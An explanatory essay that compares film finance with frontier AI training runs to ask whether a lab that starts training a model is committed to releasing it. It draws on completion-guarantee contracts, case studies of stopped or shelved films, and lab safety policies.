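# Does starting an AI training run commit a lab to releasing the model? A comparison with film finance

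## The claim, and the two production processes it compares

Principal photography is the main shooting period of a film, when most of the cast and crew are at work and the production spends much of its budget. Films lose their backing fairly often before it begins, for example because a lead actor drops out or a scandal hits the studio. Financiers rarely withdraw after it begins. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have an expensive stage, the training run, which is the computation that produces a model. The claim is that a training run works like a film shoot. Once a lab has started one, the money already spent drives the lab to release the model, whether or not anyone has finished checking that the model is safe.

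Set out as an argument, this has five steps:

1. Financiers rarely withdraw from a film once shooting has begun.
2. They stay because the money is sunk (nobody can get it back) and because a half-made film is worth almost nothing.
3. A training run is alike in both respects.
4. So a lab that begins a run will finish it.
5. So the lab will release the finished model, even if its safety evaluation is incomplete. (Safety evaluation means tests of what dangerous things a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold.)

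The last step does not follow from the one before it, because a lab could finish every run it starts and still keep half the resulting models to itself. The argument needs a further premise, that finishing a product commits its maker to releasing it. This is not quite true even in film, where it seems obvious because a film that nobody sees earns nothing at the box office. Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, gives the studio that declines to release a completed film as an example of an outcome both sides knew was possible when they signed. The premise is weaker still for AI models, because a lab can use a model without releasing it.

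The argument starts from conventional wisdom in the film trade. Adobe's *What is principal photography?* describes the first day of filming as the point of no return for producers and investors, who it says cannot recoup their costs without finishing the film. An introductory page from a software company is weak evidence of how often shoots stop, but fair evidence of what people around the business believe.

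The explanation in the second step combines two reasons, that the money is gone and that half a film has no buyers. On the second, *IP assets and film finance* (Cuntz, Muscarnera and colleagues, 2023), a study of American practice for the World Intellectual Property Organization, quotes interviewees from the industry as saying that "half-completed or failed films are worth nothing". Only this second reason justifies carrying on, because the money is gone whether or not the film gets finished. *The Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Rushton, 2014), an economist's blog post on arts projects, recommends asking on any given day what it will cost to finish and what the finished work will bring, and ignoring past spending. So an investor who stays with a troubled film may be reasoning well or may be wrongly counting money already spent, and an outsider can't tell which. The same problem arises in the comparison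 with AI. A lab's computing bill could be as unrecoverable as a film's shooting costs while a half-trained model keeps far more of its value than half a film does.

### How a film gets made

The producer makes the film, the financier pays for it and the distributor gets it to an audience. A major studio can be all three. On an independent film they are usually separate firms with contracts between them, and often another company guarantees that the film will be finished.

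| Stage | What happens | Spending | Who can say stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The producer secures rights to a story, commissions a script and looks for finance | Low by comparison | The producer, or any studio or financier who declines to back it |
| Pre-production | The producer hires cast and crew, books locations, builds sets and fixes the budget | Rising | The studio or financiers, who often do |
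| Principal photography | The crew shoots most of the footage | Usually the peak | The studio or financiers, who rarely do |
| Post-production | Editors cut the footage and add sound, effects and music | Lower, unless scenes need shooting again | The studio or financiers |
| Delivery | The producer hands the finished film to the distributor | On many independent films, the distributor pays at this point | The distributor, if the film is late or departs from the agreed terms |
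| Release | The distributor advertises the film and shows it | A further outlay, on marketing and distribution | The distributor or studio |

The right to stop a film passes from one contributor to the next as the project advances. Caves explains that each contributor's input is entirely sunk once made, and that contributor can usually do little more for the film, so it makes sense for the contract to give the decision to whoever is about to put in the next resources. For example, a producer who takes an option on a script pays the writer for a period in which to explore making the film, and they agree on the full purchase terms in advance. If the producer then buys the script, the producer also gains the right to change it, and the writer may be unable to prevent the changes.

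Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology*, an article about Caves's earlier book, applies the same logic to investors, who put in money by stages and "always hold the right to cancel". This seems slightly at odds with the idea of a point of no return, but on Caves's account investors can leave at every stage and seldom find it worthwhile once filming has begun. "Always" is probably too strong for independent productions, where a bank has typically lent against a distributor's promise to pay on delivery and would destroy its own security by halting the shoot.

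The last row of the table bears on the missing premise. After the shooting money has been spent and the film is finished, somebody still has to make a separate decision about whether to pay to advertise and distribute it. For most finished films, that decision is probably easy.

### How a model gets made

| Stage | What happens | Spending | Who can say stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Researchers train smaller models and use them to forecast what a large one will do | Computing time and salaries | Research managers and the lab's leadership |
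| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from an immense body of data | Very heavy computing | The lab's leadership |
| Post-training | Further training shapes the model's behaviour and sharpens particular skills | Moderate computing, a great deal of labour | The lab's leadership |
| Evaluation | Staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards | Testers' time and some computing | The lab's leadership, on its safety staff's advice |
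| Internal deployment | The lab's own staff use the model | The cost of running it, set against the work it does | The lab's leadership |
| Release | Outsiders get access, through an app, a programming interface or a download | The cost of serving users, set against revenue | The lab's leadership, with whatever say its board or a regulator has |

The stages are less separate in practice than the rows of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts and the source of the descriptions of pretraining and post-training, stresses that the stages overlap. During post-training, developers typically alternate between training techniques and tests until the results satisfy them. They also add components around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests, so the public receives more than the trained model. Evaluation and internal deployment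 overlap too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes labs using their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months of testing and revision before "a possible public release".

Stopping partway also works differently. A lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and can resume or redirect the run from any of them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) builds on this sort of flexibility. It proposes that developers test for extreme risks at regular intervals during a run, and that they should delay a planned run or pause a current one if the results are worrying enough. The developer could then study the problem, change the training method, or settle for a smaller or weaker model. A film director who dislikes the first month's footage has some of these choices, but the production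 has to keep paying the actors in the meantime, and they have other films to make.

The people who start a training run at a lab generally also decide what becomes of it, whereas on an independent film the power to stop is divided among firms with different interests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs before deployment, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. Shevlane and colleagues imagined that a risky run might one day need approval from an outside auditor or regulator before it could start. That would make the arrangement more like film, where a producer cannot shoot with other people's money without their consent.

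Internal deployment is the only row with no counterpart in film. A lab can use an unreleased model to write code and run research, but a studio cannot use an unreleased film to improve its next one. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, includes models that a company only ever uses in-house. Delaney and colleagues add that a lab whose model speeds up AI research may hesitate to release it because release would help competitors.

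A lab also doesn't have to sell the same model it trains. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to hold back a large model, train cheaper models on its outputs (distillation), and offer those to customers instead. The lab would then earn money from the completed run without releasing the model it produced.

### Terms for the decision to stop

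A *sunk cost* is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Tuition fees, for example, stay paid whether or not the graduate works in the field. Few costs are entirely sunk, which is presumably why LSE, summarising Gerben Bakker's research on the economic history of film, defines sunk costs as investments that cannot be "fully recovered". The recoverable part counts as stopping value, discussed below.

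The *remaining cost*, R, is what one must still give up to finish a project. For someone halfway through painting a fence, it is the rest of the paint and another afternoon. R normally falls as a project advances, and this alone can make finishing more attractive every week without anyone committing a fallacy.

The *stopping value*, S, of a project is the value of what can be resold or reused if it stops now, minus the costs of cancelling. It can be negative, for example when a couple call off a wedding and owe the caterer more than they get for reselling the dress.

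A *point of no return* is the moment after which stopping is worse than finishing for the party who decides, whatever news is likely to arrive. A tired swimmer two-thirds of the way across a lake, for example, reaches land sooner by going on than by turning back. Because the definition concerns the party who decides, a project can be past the point for its bank but not for its producer. The point also depends on what news is likely, so a project prone to bad surprises reaches it later than a predictable one, if at all. For a lab that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), release fits the definition better than the start of training does, because nobody can recall the copies.

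*Lock-in* is any contractual, financial or psychological arrangement that makes a course of action hard to abandon. For example, a phone contract with an exit fee keeps customers who would rather change network. Lock-in does not require sunk costs, because the fee applies equally to a customer who signed this morning and has paid nothing.

### Three things "commitment" can mean

The missing premise says that finishing a model *commits* the lab to releasing it, and the word can carry at least three meanings.

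A commitment can be a legal duty, which another party can enforce. A producer who has contracted to deliver a film has a legal duty to deliver it. A lab that has leased computing capacity may owe rent whether or not it uses the machines, but this does not oblige it to train a model, let alone release one. Some legal duties instead constrain release. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), certain regulatory frameworks require companies to justify going ahead with deployment, so having trained a model is presumably not sufficient justification.

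A commitment can mean a public promise, and breaking one does some damage to its maker's reputation. Labs have made promises about *not* proceeding. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company substantially revised the policy in February 2026. A lab can rewrite its own promise, but changing a contract generally requires the other party's agreement.

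A lab's promise can become a legal duty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, require developers to describe how they manage risk and then to comply with what they wrote. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for what the plan must contain.

Finally, it can mean a settled expectation, which everybody plans around although nobody has signed or promised anything. Staff expect their work to ship, and investors expect something to sell. This is the most plausible reading of the missing premise, but also the hardest to test, because no document records the expectation. The expectation may also be changing. Among the researchers in *AI Researchers' Views* who clearly addressed the question, more expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house than to deploy them publicly.

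### What evidence bears on each step

The claim that financiers stay once shooting begins (step 1) can be tested against the record of productions that collapsed mid-shoot. Finished films that studios shelved bear on a separate question, whether completion leads to release even in the film industry. Evidence of financiers' reasons for staying (step 2) comes from the contracts they sign before shooting starts, and from research on when people continue projects because they calculate that it is worthwhile and when they do so because they are reluctant to admit a loss.

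Judging whether a training run resembles a film shoot (step 3) requires knowing what a lab owes when the run starts and what it could salvage by stopping. Those facts also bear on whether labs finish what they begin (step 4), as do any runs that labs have paused or abandoned. Paused or abandoned runs are hard to count from outside, since a lab has little reason to announce a run that came to nothing.

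Step 5, from finished model to release, has the most direct evidence, which covers how labs evaluate safety between the end of training and release, and which trained models they delayed, restricted, withheld or withdrew. One model that a lab finished but withheld is enough to refute the missing premise as a strict rule. The premise could still hold as a tendency despite many such cases, particularly if labs withheld those models for commercial reasons and released models whose safety evaluation was unfinished.

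## How a film's money is committed before shooting starts

An independent producer typically has a script, some interested actors and very little money. Banks don't lend on a script alone, so the producer borrows against a distributor's signed promise to buy the finished film. Contracts built around that promise are most of what keeps financiers from pulling out during a shoot, and everyone normally signs them before shooting starts.

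### Borrowing against a promise to buy

The most common arrangement for independent films in the United States is the negative pickup deal, named after the film negative that the distributor picks up at the end. As Cuntz and colleagues describe it, the producer assembles a script, budget, director and leading cast, and a distributor signs a pre-sale contract. The distributor agrees to pay a fixed sum, the *minimum guarantee*, for the right to show the film in certain territories, but only if the producer delivers it on time and according to the script. The distributor then owes the money however badly the film does with audiences.

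The producer takes the contract to a bank, which usually lends about 80% of the promised sum if the distributor is a major studio and about 60% if it is a smaller company. When the film is delivered, the distributor pays the bank. The bank earns interest and fees but no share of the film's profits, so it has little reason to care whether the film is good. Once somebody else has guaranteed delivery, the bank's main risk is that the distributor will go bankrupt, which Cuntz and colleagues report rarely happens.

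The bank lends less than the pre-sale is worth, so the producer usually needs other funding. Many governments offer tax credits to productions that spend money in their territory, and lenders accept the expected credit as security. A *gap loan* is based on a sales agent's estimate of what the unsold territories will fetch. It costs more than the main loan and is repaid after it. Insurers have done badly covering this kind of risk. AXA began covering gap loans in 1993, and Insurance Journal (2001) reported that many of the disputed claims were still in court eight years later. Equity investors buy a share in the company the producer sets up for that one film, and they collect only after the lenders and the distributor have been paid.

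The producer of an invented $20 million film might raise the money like this:

| Source | Amount | What the financier is relying on |
|---|---|---|
| Main bank loan | $12 million | A major studio's promise to pay $15 million on delivery |
| Tax-credit loan | $3 million | The government's payment of the credit |
| Gap loan | $1 million | Sales to territories that nobody has bought yet |
| Equity | $4 million | Whatever the film earns after everyone else has taken their money |

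If nobody finishes this film, the studio never has to pay its $15 million, there is nothing to sell to the remaining territories, and the equity is worthless. Part of the tax credit might still be available, depending on the scheme.

### What must be in place at closing

Closing is when the parties sign and the money becomes available. Before then, they have to agree on what the film is, who will make it and what it will cost.

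The completion guarantor, the company that promises the financiers a finished film, is often the most demanding reader of these documents. Film Finances, the oldest such company, examines the script, shooting schedule and budget in detail before meeting the people involved. If it thinks the project is feasible, it issues a conditional letter of intent. The producer must show that the financing equals the budget, that capable people are available, that insurance and locations are in order, and that the production company owns the rights it needs to make the film.

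Its standard contract, published as the Irish Film and Television Network's *Sample Completion Bond*, requires the producer, the financier, the distributors and the guarantor each to initial a copy of the script, schedule and budget, so nobody can later claim to have been promised a different film. The guarantor can reject the director or a lead actor, but only over cost or reliability, not on artistic grounds. It must also approve their written contracts and the insurance.

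The insurance covers the loss of a cast member. When John Candy died in 1994 with a fifth of *Wagons East* still to shoot, the producers collected $14.5 million, according to Insurance Journal. The financiers also want control of the physical film, so the laboratory that processes and stores the footage signs an agreement that the financier's claim to it comes ahead of the laboratory's own.

The condition that matters most for withdrawal is that the guarantee takes effect only if the whole *strike price* is available. This is the amount the guarantor thinks it will take to complete and deliver the film. Concoff (2018), in *Motion Picture Completion Guarantee Structure*, a lawyer's guide first published in 2008, says the cash must be in the producer's hands or "irrevocably available". According to the Irish Film and Television Network, when a film has several financiers, they often sign a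 mutual funding agreement because each wants the "unfettered commitment" of the others. Money that will arrive only on delivery can't count towards the strike price, so producers who are short often have to defer part of their fees and take them out of the delivery payments.

Some productions start before their main loan closes. Cuntz and colleagues describe bridge loans that cover commitments in the meantime, at 2–3% interest *per week* plus high fees. A producer who takes one starts spending before the main lender has any obligation, so not every film's financiers are committed by the first day of filming.

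### Pay-or-play

Some costs become unavoidable long before the shoot. A sought-after actor who agrees to keep two months free for a film must turn down other work, and may want protection in case the producer cancels. Under a *pay-or-play* contract, the producer owes the actor's fee even if the film is never made.

Eva Green had such a contract for *A Patriot*, a dystopian thriller due to start production in late 2019. Rosenblatt (2023), a law firm, puts her fee at $1 million on a $10 million film. The production collapsed and she sued. The High Court in London held in April 2023 that she was entitled to the full fee, and dismissed the claims that the production company and a finance company had brought against her, as Maitland Chambers' *High Court hands down judgment in favour of the actor Eva Green* records. (Barristers from Maitland represented her.)

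Pay-or-play fees commit a producer before the money is spent, because they are owed even if the film is cancelled. If a $10 million film has $1 million of these fees, cancelling it saves at most $9 million, even on the day the actor signs. The possible saving shrinks as the fees take up more of the budget.

These clauses also help the producer, who can drop an actor by paying the fee, with less to argue about afterwards. Presumably that is why the Film Finances contract treats the absence of a pay-or-play clause as a reasonable ground for rejecting a performer's contract. Another ground is a "stop date", after which the performer is free to leave. A guarantor may have to finish the film itself, so it wants to be able to dismiss actors and to prevent them from leaving.

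### Leaving halfway through

Suppose the bank in the invented example has paid out $8 million of its $12 million loan when it begins to doubt the film. It is still better off paying the remaining $4 million if the other financiers also keep paying, because the studio's payment on delivery will then repay the whole $12 million with interest. If the bank stops, the shoot halts, nobody delivers a film and the studio owes nothing, so the bank loses its security.

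The bank would also probably be in breach of contract, since it promised the producer the money and may have promised the other financiers as well. They would face losses as a result and would probably sue. A financier might have a defence if the producer had defaulted first, but even a successful defence would not restore the collateral.

The contracts largely prevent a bank from stopping payment at this point and leaving the guarantor to cover the shortfall. Concoff notes that guarantors generally cannot give a "financial guarantee", meaning a promise that the original budget money will turn up. They cover the cost of finishing the film beyond the strike price, while the financiers are responsible for the strike price itself.

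Equity investors have less leverage than the bank. Once their money is in the production account, they have nothing left to withhold, and they are paid last from any money the film brings in. O'Reilly's *The Completion Guarantee*, a chapter from a guide to film finance, warns that financiers of an uncompleted film would lose their investment "without a hope of return". Financiers buy completion guarantees because of this risk, and the warning is too pessimistic for those who have one.

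### How the completion guarantee works

A completion guarantee is a promise to the financiers that the film will reach the distributor on time and to an agreed specification, at no further cost to them, or that they will get their money back. A few specialist companies, backed by insurers, sell these guarantees. Schneidmiller (2024), in *Bond, Completion Bond*, reports that most independent productions use one, though those with budgets below $5 million seldom do.

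Published fees for the guarantee are similar once rebates are subtracted. A lawyer whom Cuntz and colleagues interviewed put the fee at 5–6% of the budget and said the producer gets about half of it back if nobody calls on the guarantee. The Irish Film and Television Network gives 4.5%, with a third refunded. Concoff and Schneidmiller give roughly 2–3%, and Concoff adds that rebates have become uncommon. The producer of a trouble-free film therefore probably pays about 3% or a little less, which is up to $150,000 on a $5 million budget.

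The producer must also set aside a contingency, usually 10% of the budget. The guarantor pays only after the production has spent both the budget and the contingency. Guarantors turn away projects they think are underfunded. Steve Mangel, who runs the guarantor UniFi, told Schneidmiller that it could turn away 20–30% of the projects it considers for this reason.

#### Watching the shoot

Once filming starts, the guarantor reads each day's plan and the previous day's report, and reviews the costs with the production's accountant every week. One company, Media Guarantors, keeps the production's money in an escrow account and releases it weekly. The Film Finances contract requires the producer to estimate each week, item by item, what it will cost to complete the film. This estimate is the remaining cost, R. Probably few other industries calculate it so often for the party who will pay if it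 rises.

Most interventions are routine. Cole, writing in the Los Angeles Business Journal, describes a film close to going over budget whose producers had rented 85 hotel rooms for a location shoot. Film Finances noticed, and the production moved back to sets in Los Angeles. Film Finances' standard contract also lets it order the dismissal of anyone on the production if it judges in good faith that it may become liable, subject to its agreements with the distributors and financiers. If the producer doesn't fix the problem within two business days of a written notice, Film Finances can take over the bank accounts, staff and equipment and complete the film itself.

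Guarantors don't like taking over a production, and Concoff says they rarely do because they would also take on the producer's obligations to other people. Cole compares it to a lender foreclosing on a building and then having to manage it.

#### Finishing or repaying

When a film is in serious trouble, the guarantor has three options, according to Coupe's law-journal article *Guarantying a Hit (or Miss)*. The guarantor can make the producer finish and pay the overrun, take over and finish the film itself, or abandon the production and repay what the financiers have spent, with interest, up to a limit in the contract.

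The guarantor's choice between finishing and abandoning a film depends heavily on timing. Suppose a production has spent $15 million of its $20 million budget and needs another $8 million to finish. With only $5 million left in the budget, finishing would cost the guarantor $3 million, while abandoning would cost it $15 million plus interest. But if the production has spent only $4 million and the estimate for the rest has risen from $16 million to $25 million, finishing would cost $9 million and abandoning $4 million plus interest. Both examples leave out insurance and legal fees. A guarantor considering only its own losses would finish the first film and abandon the second. Abandonment should therefore be most likely when something goes very wrong early in a shoot, and less likely as the shoot goes on.

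The guarantor may also recover the cost of an overrun from the film's receipts, after the lenders and investors have been repaid. It can't do this if the film is abandoned, because there will be no receipts.

When a film has a completion guarantee, its financiers have largely handed the guarantor the decision whether to continue a troubled production, and have paid for this service in advance. If the production continues, that need not reflect the financiers' loyalty or foolishness. The guarantor has its own reasons to finish the film, set by a contract signed before anyone has become attached to the footage.

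The guarantor's promise is limited, though. The Film Finances contract excludes the cost of scenes that were not in the script, as well as publicity and legal fees beyond the budget. The guarantor also does not promise that anyone will distribute or sell the film, or that it will make money. The O'Reilly chapter opens with a guarantor telling a sales agent: "After we deliver, it's your problem mate!" So even the contract that commits people most firmly to finishing a film does not guarantee its release.

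### *Malcolm X*

Spike Lee's *Malcolm X* (1992) is the best-known case of a guarantor refusing to pay for more work on a film. Lee had asked Warner Bros. for more than $30 million and received $28 million. When he asked Francis Ford Coppola for advice, Coppola told him to "get the movie company pregnant", according to Moviefone's *18 Things You Never Knew About 'Malcolm X'*. Coppola meant that, as a negotiating tactic, Lee should take production past the point of no return, when the studio could no longer abort it.

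The film went about $5 million over budget. Its guarantor, the Completion Bond Company, took control in December 1991, as Lee was finishing filming in New York. The Los Angeles Times' *Funding to Finish Lee's 'X' Halted* describes what happened the following spring. A lawyer for the company wrote on 26 March that it would pay for no work after the next day. The company faxed layoff notices to the film's editors and accused Lee's office of intercepting them. Editing continued, although it was unclear who was paying for it.

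Much of the quarrel was about the film's length. Lee's rough cut ran four hours. The newspaper's sources said that his contract was for a three-hour film, and that the guarantor wanted one of two hours and twenty minutes, which would need less post-production work and might sell better. Moviefone says instead that Warner had insisted on no more than two hours and fifteen minutes. The Irish Film and Television Network compares a guarantor in control of a film to a receiver appointed over a company, whose role is to do the minimum needed to complete and deliver what the distributor was promised. A director making an epic was likely to disagree with the guarantor about what that minimum was.

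Bill Cosby, Oprah Winfrey, Magic Johnson and other Black celebrities gave Lee the money to continue. He said that without them he would have had to shut down post-production. The guarantor's lawyers replied that their client had already spent millions to keep the film going, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spike Lee Gets by With a Little Help From His Friends* (1992). TCM's *Malcolm X (1992)* says that Warner had enough cash to finish the film but let the guarantor freeze production instead. The finished film ran for three hours and twenty-two minutes.

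Coppola's advice partly worked. The companies with the strongest contractual ties to the film were prepared to let work stop after shooting had ended and around $33 million had been committed, so a large sunk cost did not bind them to pay whatever was asked. The film still got made because the remaining cost was small enough for a few rich admirers to cover. It is also hard to call this an ordinary withdrawal, since the guarantor seems to have thought it was refusing to pay for a longer film than it had promised, while Lee thought it was stopping him from finishing the one he was making.

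### What counts as delivery

The financing of an independent film depends on delivery, which means meeting a long list of technical and contractual requirements. Distributors occasionally object that the producer did not shoot the approved script. Concoff says that contracts commonly send such disputes to a quick arbitration, where the arbitrator either finds that the film complies or lists what the guarantor must correct. Most disputes end in a settlement, but one over a film called *Starbright* did not.

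In the Court of Appeal case *European Film Bonds & Ors -v- Lotus Holdings & Ors* (2021), European Film Bonds and a group of insurers had guaranteed the film *Starbright*. If they failed to deliver it or discontinued production, they would have to repay its backers more than $17 million. They sent the film materials to Lotus, the sales agent, on 30 May 2018, but Lotus objected to the quality. The contract gave the guarantors two opportunities to fix any defects, with a deadline at each step. They took the materials back, worked on them and redelivered them in August. Lotus objected again on 5 September.

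A week later the guarantor asked a second time for the materials back. Lotus had three days to "return" them. If it missed the deadline, the contract treated the film as complete and delivered, whatever its condition. Lotus gave the materials to FedEx in Los Angeles on the second day, without choosing weekend delivery, and they reached London in two parcels on the fifth and sixth days.

The High Court held in 2020 that returning something means getting it to the other party, and the Court of Appeal agreed the next year. Its judges accepted that Lotus's reading of the word was probably the more common one, as Allen & Overy's *The point of no return* notes, but thought the context supported the other reading, since the guarantor needed to have the materials to repair them. So the guarantors owed nothing. Maitland Chambers' *European Film Bonds A/S & others v Lotus Holdings LLC & others* describes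 the claim as reportedly one of the largest ever made on a completion guarantee. A Maitland barrister acted for the winning side here too. Neither court had to decide whether the film was good or met the specification.

A backer of *Starbright* could have kept funding the film to the end, with a guarantee against non-delivery, and still lost the benefit of that guarantee because of a courier booking. Completion therefore protects financiers somewhat less than people usually assume. A distributor or sales agent who no longer wants a film has an incentive to find fault with it, while a guarantor has an incentive to insist that it is finished.

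### A studio spending its own money

Very little of this applies when a major studio makes a film for itself. Studios generally borrow against the whole company's credit rather than taking out a loan for each film, and they distribute what they make. No outside distributor's payment depends on delivery, no lender would lose its collateral if one shoot halted, and there is usually no guarantor. People in the business call such films "self-bonded". Some studio films do have guarantees, particularly co-productions and those with costly effects or difficult locations.

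A studio can therefore stop a shoot at any point, in the sense that nobody is likely to have a contractual right to a finished film. It would still owe its pay-or-play actors and have to settle with crew and suppliers. It would also still have an economic reason to finish, because stopping would leave it with an incomplete film.

*Heaven's Gate* shows what can happen without a guarantor. United Artists budgeted the western at $12 million and spent more than $40 million, and the film flopped. The studio's parent, the insurance group Transamerica, sold the studio in 1981. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurer Guarantees That Movies Have an Ending* points out the irony that Transamerica bought the Completion Bond Company nine years later. A guarantor receiving weekly estimates might have intervened well before spending reached $40 million. United Artists could have intervened too, but either didn't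 or did so too late.

An AI lab is more like a studio than an independent producer. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because contracts between separate firms best explain why financiers stay with a film, and studios mostly don't use such contracts.

### How often anyone withdraws

No source gives a count of films that lost their financing after shooting began. The available figures come mainly from guarantors and measure how often guarantors get into trouble.

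The best of them is in the same 1990 Los Angeles Times article. In its first nine years, the Completion Bond Company guaranteed more than 530 films and paid losses on fewer than 20 (under 4%). Several of those were presumably films finished late or over budget, like *Yentl*, on which the company paid more than $1 million and took over post-production. *Show Them the Money!*, a 1997 trade report by Chetwynd, says there was only one significant crisis in 1996, in a business that Steve Ransohoff of Film Finances put at about 350 films a year. Ransohoff guessed, when speaking to Cole, that fewer than 5% of productions had problems and that takeovers were rarer still. In 2024 the people Schneidmiller interviewed called takeovers "rare" and claims "relatively infrequent", but gave no numbers.

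These people sell guarantees, and some of their claims are doubtful. The Film Finances website advertises more than 6,000 films and a record of "100%" on schedule and on budget, but the company spent more than $15 million of its own money finishing Terry Gilliam's *The Adventures of Baron Munchausen*, which went far over budget. Still, their testimony has been consistent for more than thirty years, and people who rely on the guarantees agree with it. A former distribution executive told Cuntz and colleagues that financiers rarely call in their guarantees, and that the trade usually regards a film as doomed when they do.

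A more serious problem is that the figures may omit shoots that stopped because the backer stopped paying, since guarantors do not insure against a financier who fails to provide the budget. Guarantors also reject the projects they consider weakest, and most of the cheapest films never approach them. Projects without a guarantor can fare worse. Insurance Journal reports that a British company, Flashpoint, raised financing that eventually reached $250 million for several television series in 1997–98, against insured future revenues. It never completed some of the series and never began production on others.

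The evidence that financiers rarely withdraw once shooting has begun comes from practitioners' accounts and from the terms of the contracts. The contracts are the stronger evidence, at least for independent films with a guarantee, because under their terms a financier who withdrew would usually be worse off than one who stayed. For studio films, the only evidence is practitioners' accounts and the poor market for unfinished films.

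## Films stopped during the shoot or shelved after completion

Productions do sometimes collapse after filming has begun, and studios sometimes refuse to release films they have already paid for.

### *The Man Who Killed Don Quixote*

Terry Gilliam began filming *The Man Who Killed Don Quixote* in Spain in September 2000, with a budget of about $32 million raised mostly in Europe. On the first day, military jets from a nearby range drowned out the dialogue. On the second, a flash flood carried off equipment and changed the colour of the desert, so new footage would not match the old. Then Jean Rochefort, the seventy-year-old actor playing Quixote, could hardly sit on a horse. He flew to Paris, where doctors diagnosed a herniated disc. The producers waited some weeks for him and abandoned the shoot in November.

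The investors reportedly claimed $15 million from their insurers, who ended up with the rights to the screenplay. The insurers therefore seem to have borne most of the financial loss, but Gilliam spent years getting his script back.

Paying off this film's investors was probably cheaper than finishing it, as we would expect from the guarantor's arithmetic when a shoot goes wrong early. If the claim roughly matched what the production had spent, more than half the budget was still unspent. Finishing would also have meant finding a new Quixote, reshooting his scenes and keeping Johnny Depp and the rest of the cast available in the meantime. No financier withdrew because of doubts about the film.

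*Dark Blood* fits the pattern less well. River Phoenix died in October 1993 with most of the film shot and about two weeks of work left. The insurers still abandoned it because the story needed the missing interior scenes, and Phoenix was in them. The producers of *Wagons East*, by contrast, finished their film without John Candy. Whether a film can still be abandoned therefore depends less on how much has been spent than on what is missing and whether anyone can supply it.

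### When the money doesn't arrive

*Nailed*, a political satire directed by David O. Russell, is a better test of the financiers themselves. Capitol Films financed the film, which had a budget of about $26 million and began shooting in South Carolina in April 2008. Within weeks the actors' union told its members to stop work because the production had not secured their wages. Filming restarted and stopped several times as money arrived late or not at all, and the crew eventually left with a small part of the script unfilmed. Russell quit in 2010. Other people finished the film, which came out in 2015 as *Accidental Love*, credited to a made-up director.

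By the last of these stoppages, only a few days of shooting remained, and a finished film with Jessica Biel and Jake Gyllenhaal must have been worth more than the small cost of those days. Anyone with the cash should have paid, but the company responsible for paying apparently didn't have it. Completion guarantees don't cover the risk that the funder runs out of money.

In 2016 Gilliam tried again to make *Don Quixote*, and the producer Paulo Branco was supposed to bring about €16 million. The two fell out over money and control shortly before filming was due to start, and the shoot did not go ahead. Gilliam found other backers and shot the film the following year. The 2016 collapse cost far less than the one in 2000 because it came before the shoot.

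In none of these cases did a solvent financier choose to abandon a half-shot film. The cases fit the claim that financiers *rarely withdraw* fairly well, but they give more reason to doubt that the money keeps coming. There may also be many more cases like *Nailed*, since a small film that runs out of money halfway through usually has no famous director and people have little reason to write about it. The collapse in 2000 is so well documented partly because a second crew was on the set, shooting footage intended for a making-of documentary.

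### *Batgirl*

*Batgirl* was a $90 million superhero film that Warner Bros. made for its streaming service, HBO Max. Filming ended in the spring of 2022. At about the same time, the studio's parent company merged with Discovery, and the new management wanted fewer expensive films made only for streaming. In August it cancelled *Batgirl* and recorded the cost as a loss.

*Batgirl* was still in post-production, with effects work to do, when Warner stopped it, although people often call it a finished film. Warner had already spent most of the production budget. This is the clearest exception to the rule about stopping, and the studio was spending its own money.

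Warner also avoided the cost of a cinema release, which it had considered as an alternative to streaming. Press estimates at the time put marketing at $30–50 million in the United States alone, with tens of millions more for the rest of the world. This could have nearly doubled the company's spending on the film. Peter Safran, who took over Warner's superhero films a few months later, gave another reason, saying that *Batgirl* was not fit to release and would have damaged the brand. Very few people outside the company have seen the film, so his claim is hard to assess.

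Warner dropped an animated film, *Scoob! Holiday Haunt*, on the same day. Its makers still recorded the music, reportedly because they had already paid for the studio and the musicians. Neither film has been released.

### *Coyote vs. Acme*

*Coyote vs. Acme* is a clearer case because Warner had finished the film. Lang (2026), in *'Coyote Vs. Acme' Cost WB $70M, Ketchup Paid $50M For It*, puts the production cost at $70 million and says Warner originally planned the film for HBO Max. It had done well in test screenings, according to Coyle (2026), in *Warner Bros. axed ‘Coyote vs. Acme’ three years ago*. In November 2023 Warner announced that it would not release the film and would instead take a write-off of about $30 million.

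Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner, badly needed money. Hetzner (2023), in *First 'Batgirl,' now Roadrunner*, reports that the company had $45 billion of liabilities and that its chief executive had said his priority was to reduce its debts. Its shares had fallen by a fifth that week.

In response to the announcement, several filmmakers cancelled meetings with the studio, and within days Warner agreed to let the film's makers look for another distributor. Warner wanted $75–80 million, according to Kidscreen's *Ketchup Entertainment rescues Coyote vs. Acme*, and showed the film to Netflix, Amazon and Paramount. It rejected their offers. In March 2025 it sold the film to Ketchup Entertainment, a small independent distributor, for about $50 million.

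Warner asked for slightly more than the film had cost. A buyer only has reason to care what a film will earn, so the price looks a little like an attempt to recover sunk costs, but it could equally have been an ordinary opening offer. Warner spent more than a year holding out for a price that nobody would pay.

Ketchup released *Coyote vs. Acme* in American cinemas on 28 August 2026. The film earned an estimated $15.5 million in its first weekend, five times the distributor's previous best. It had grossed $50.3 million in America after 21 days (Lang, 2026, *'Coyote Vs. Acme' Crosses $50M Domestic Box Office*) and about $126 million worldwide by late October.

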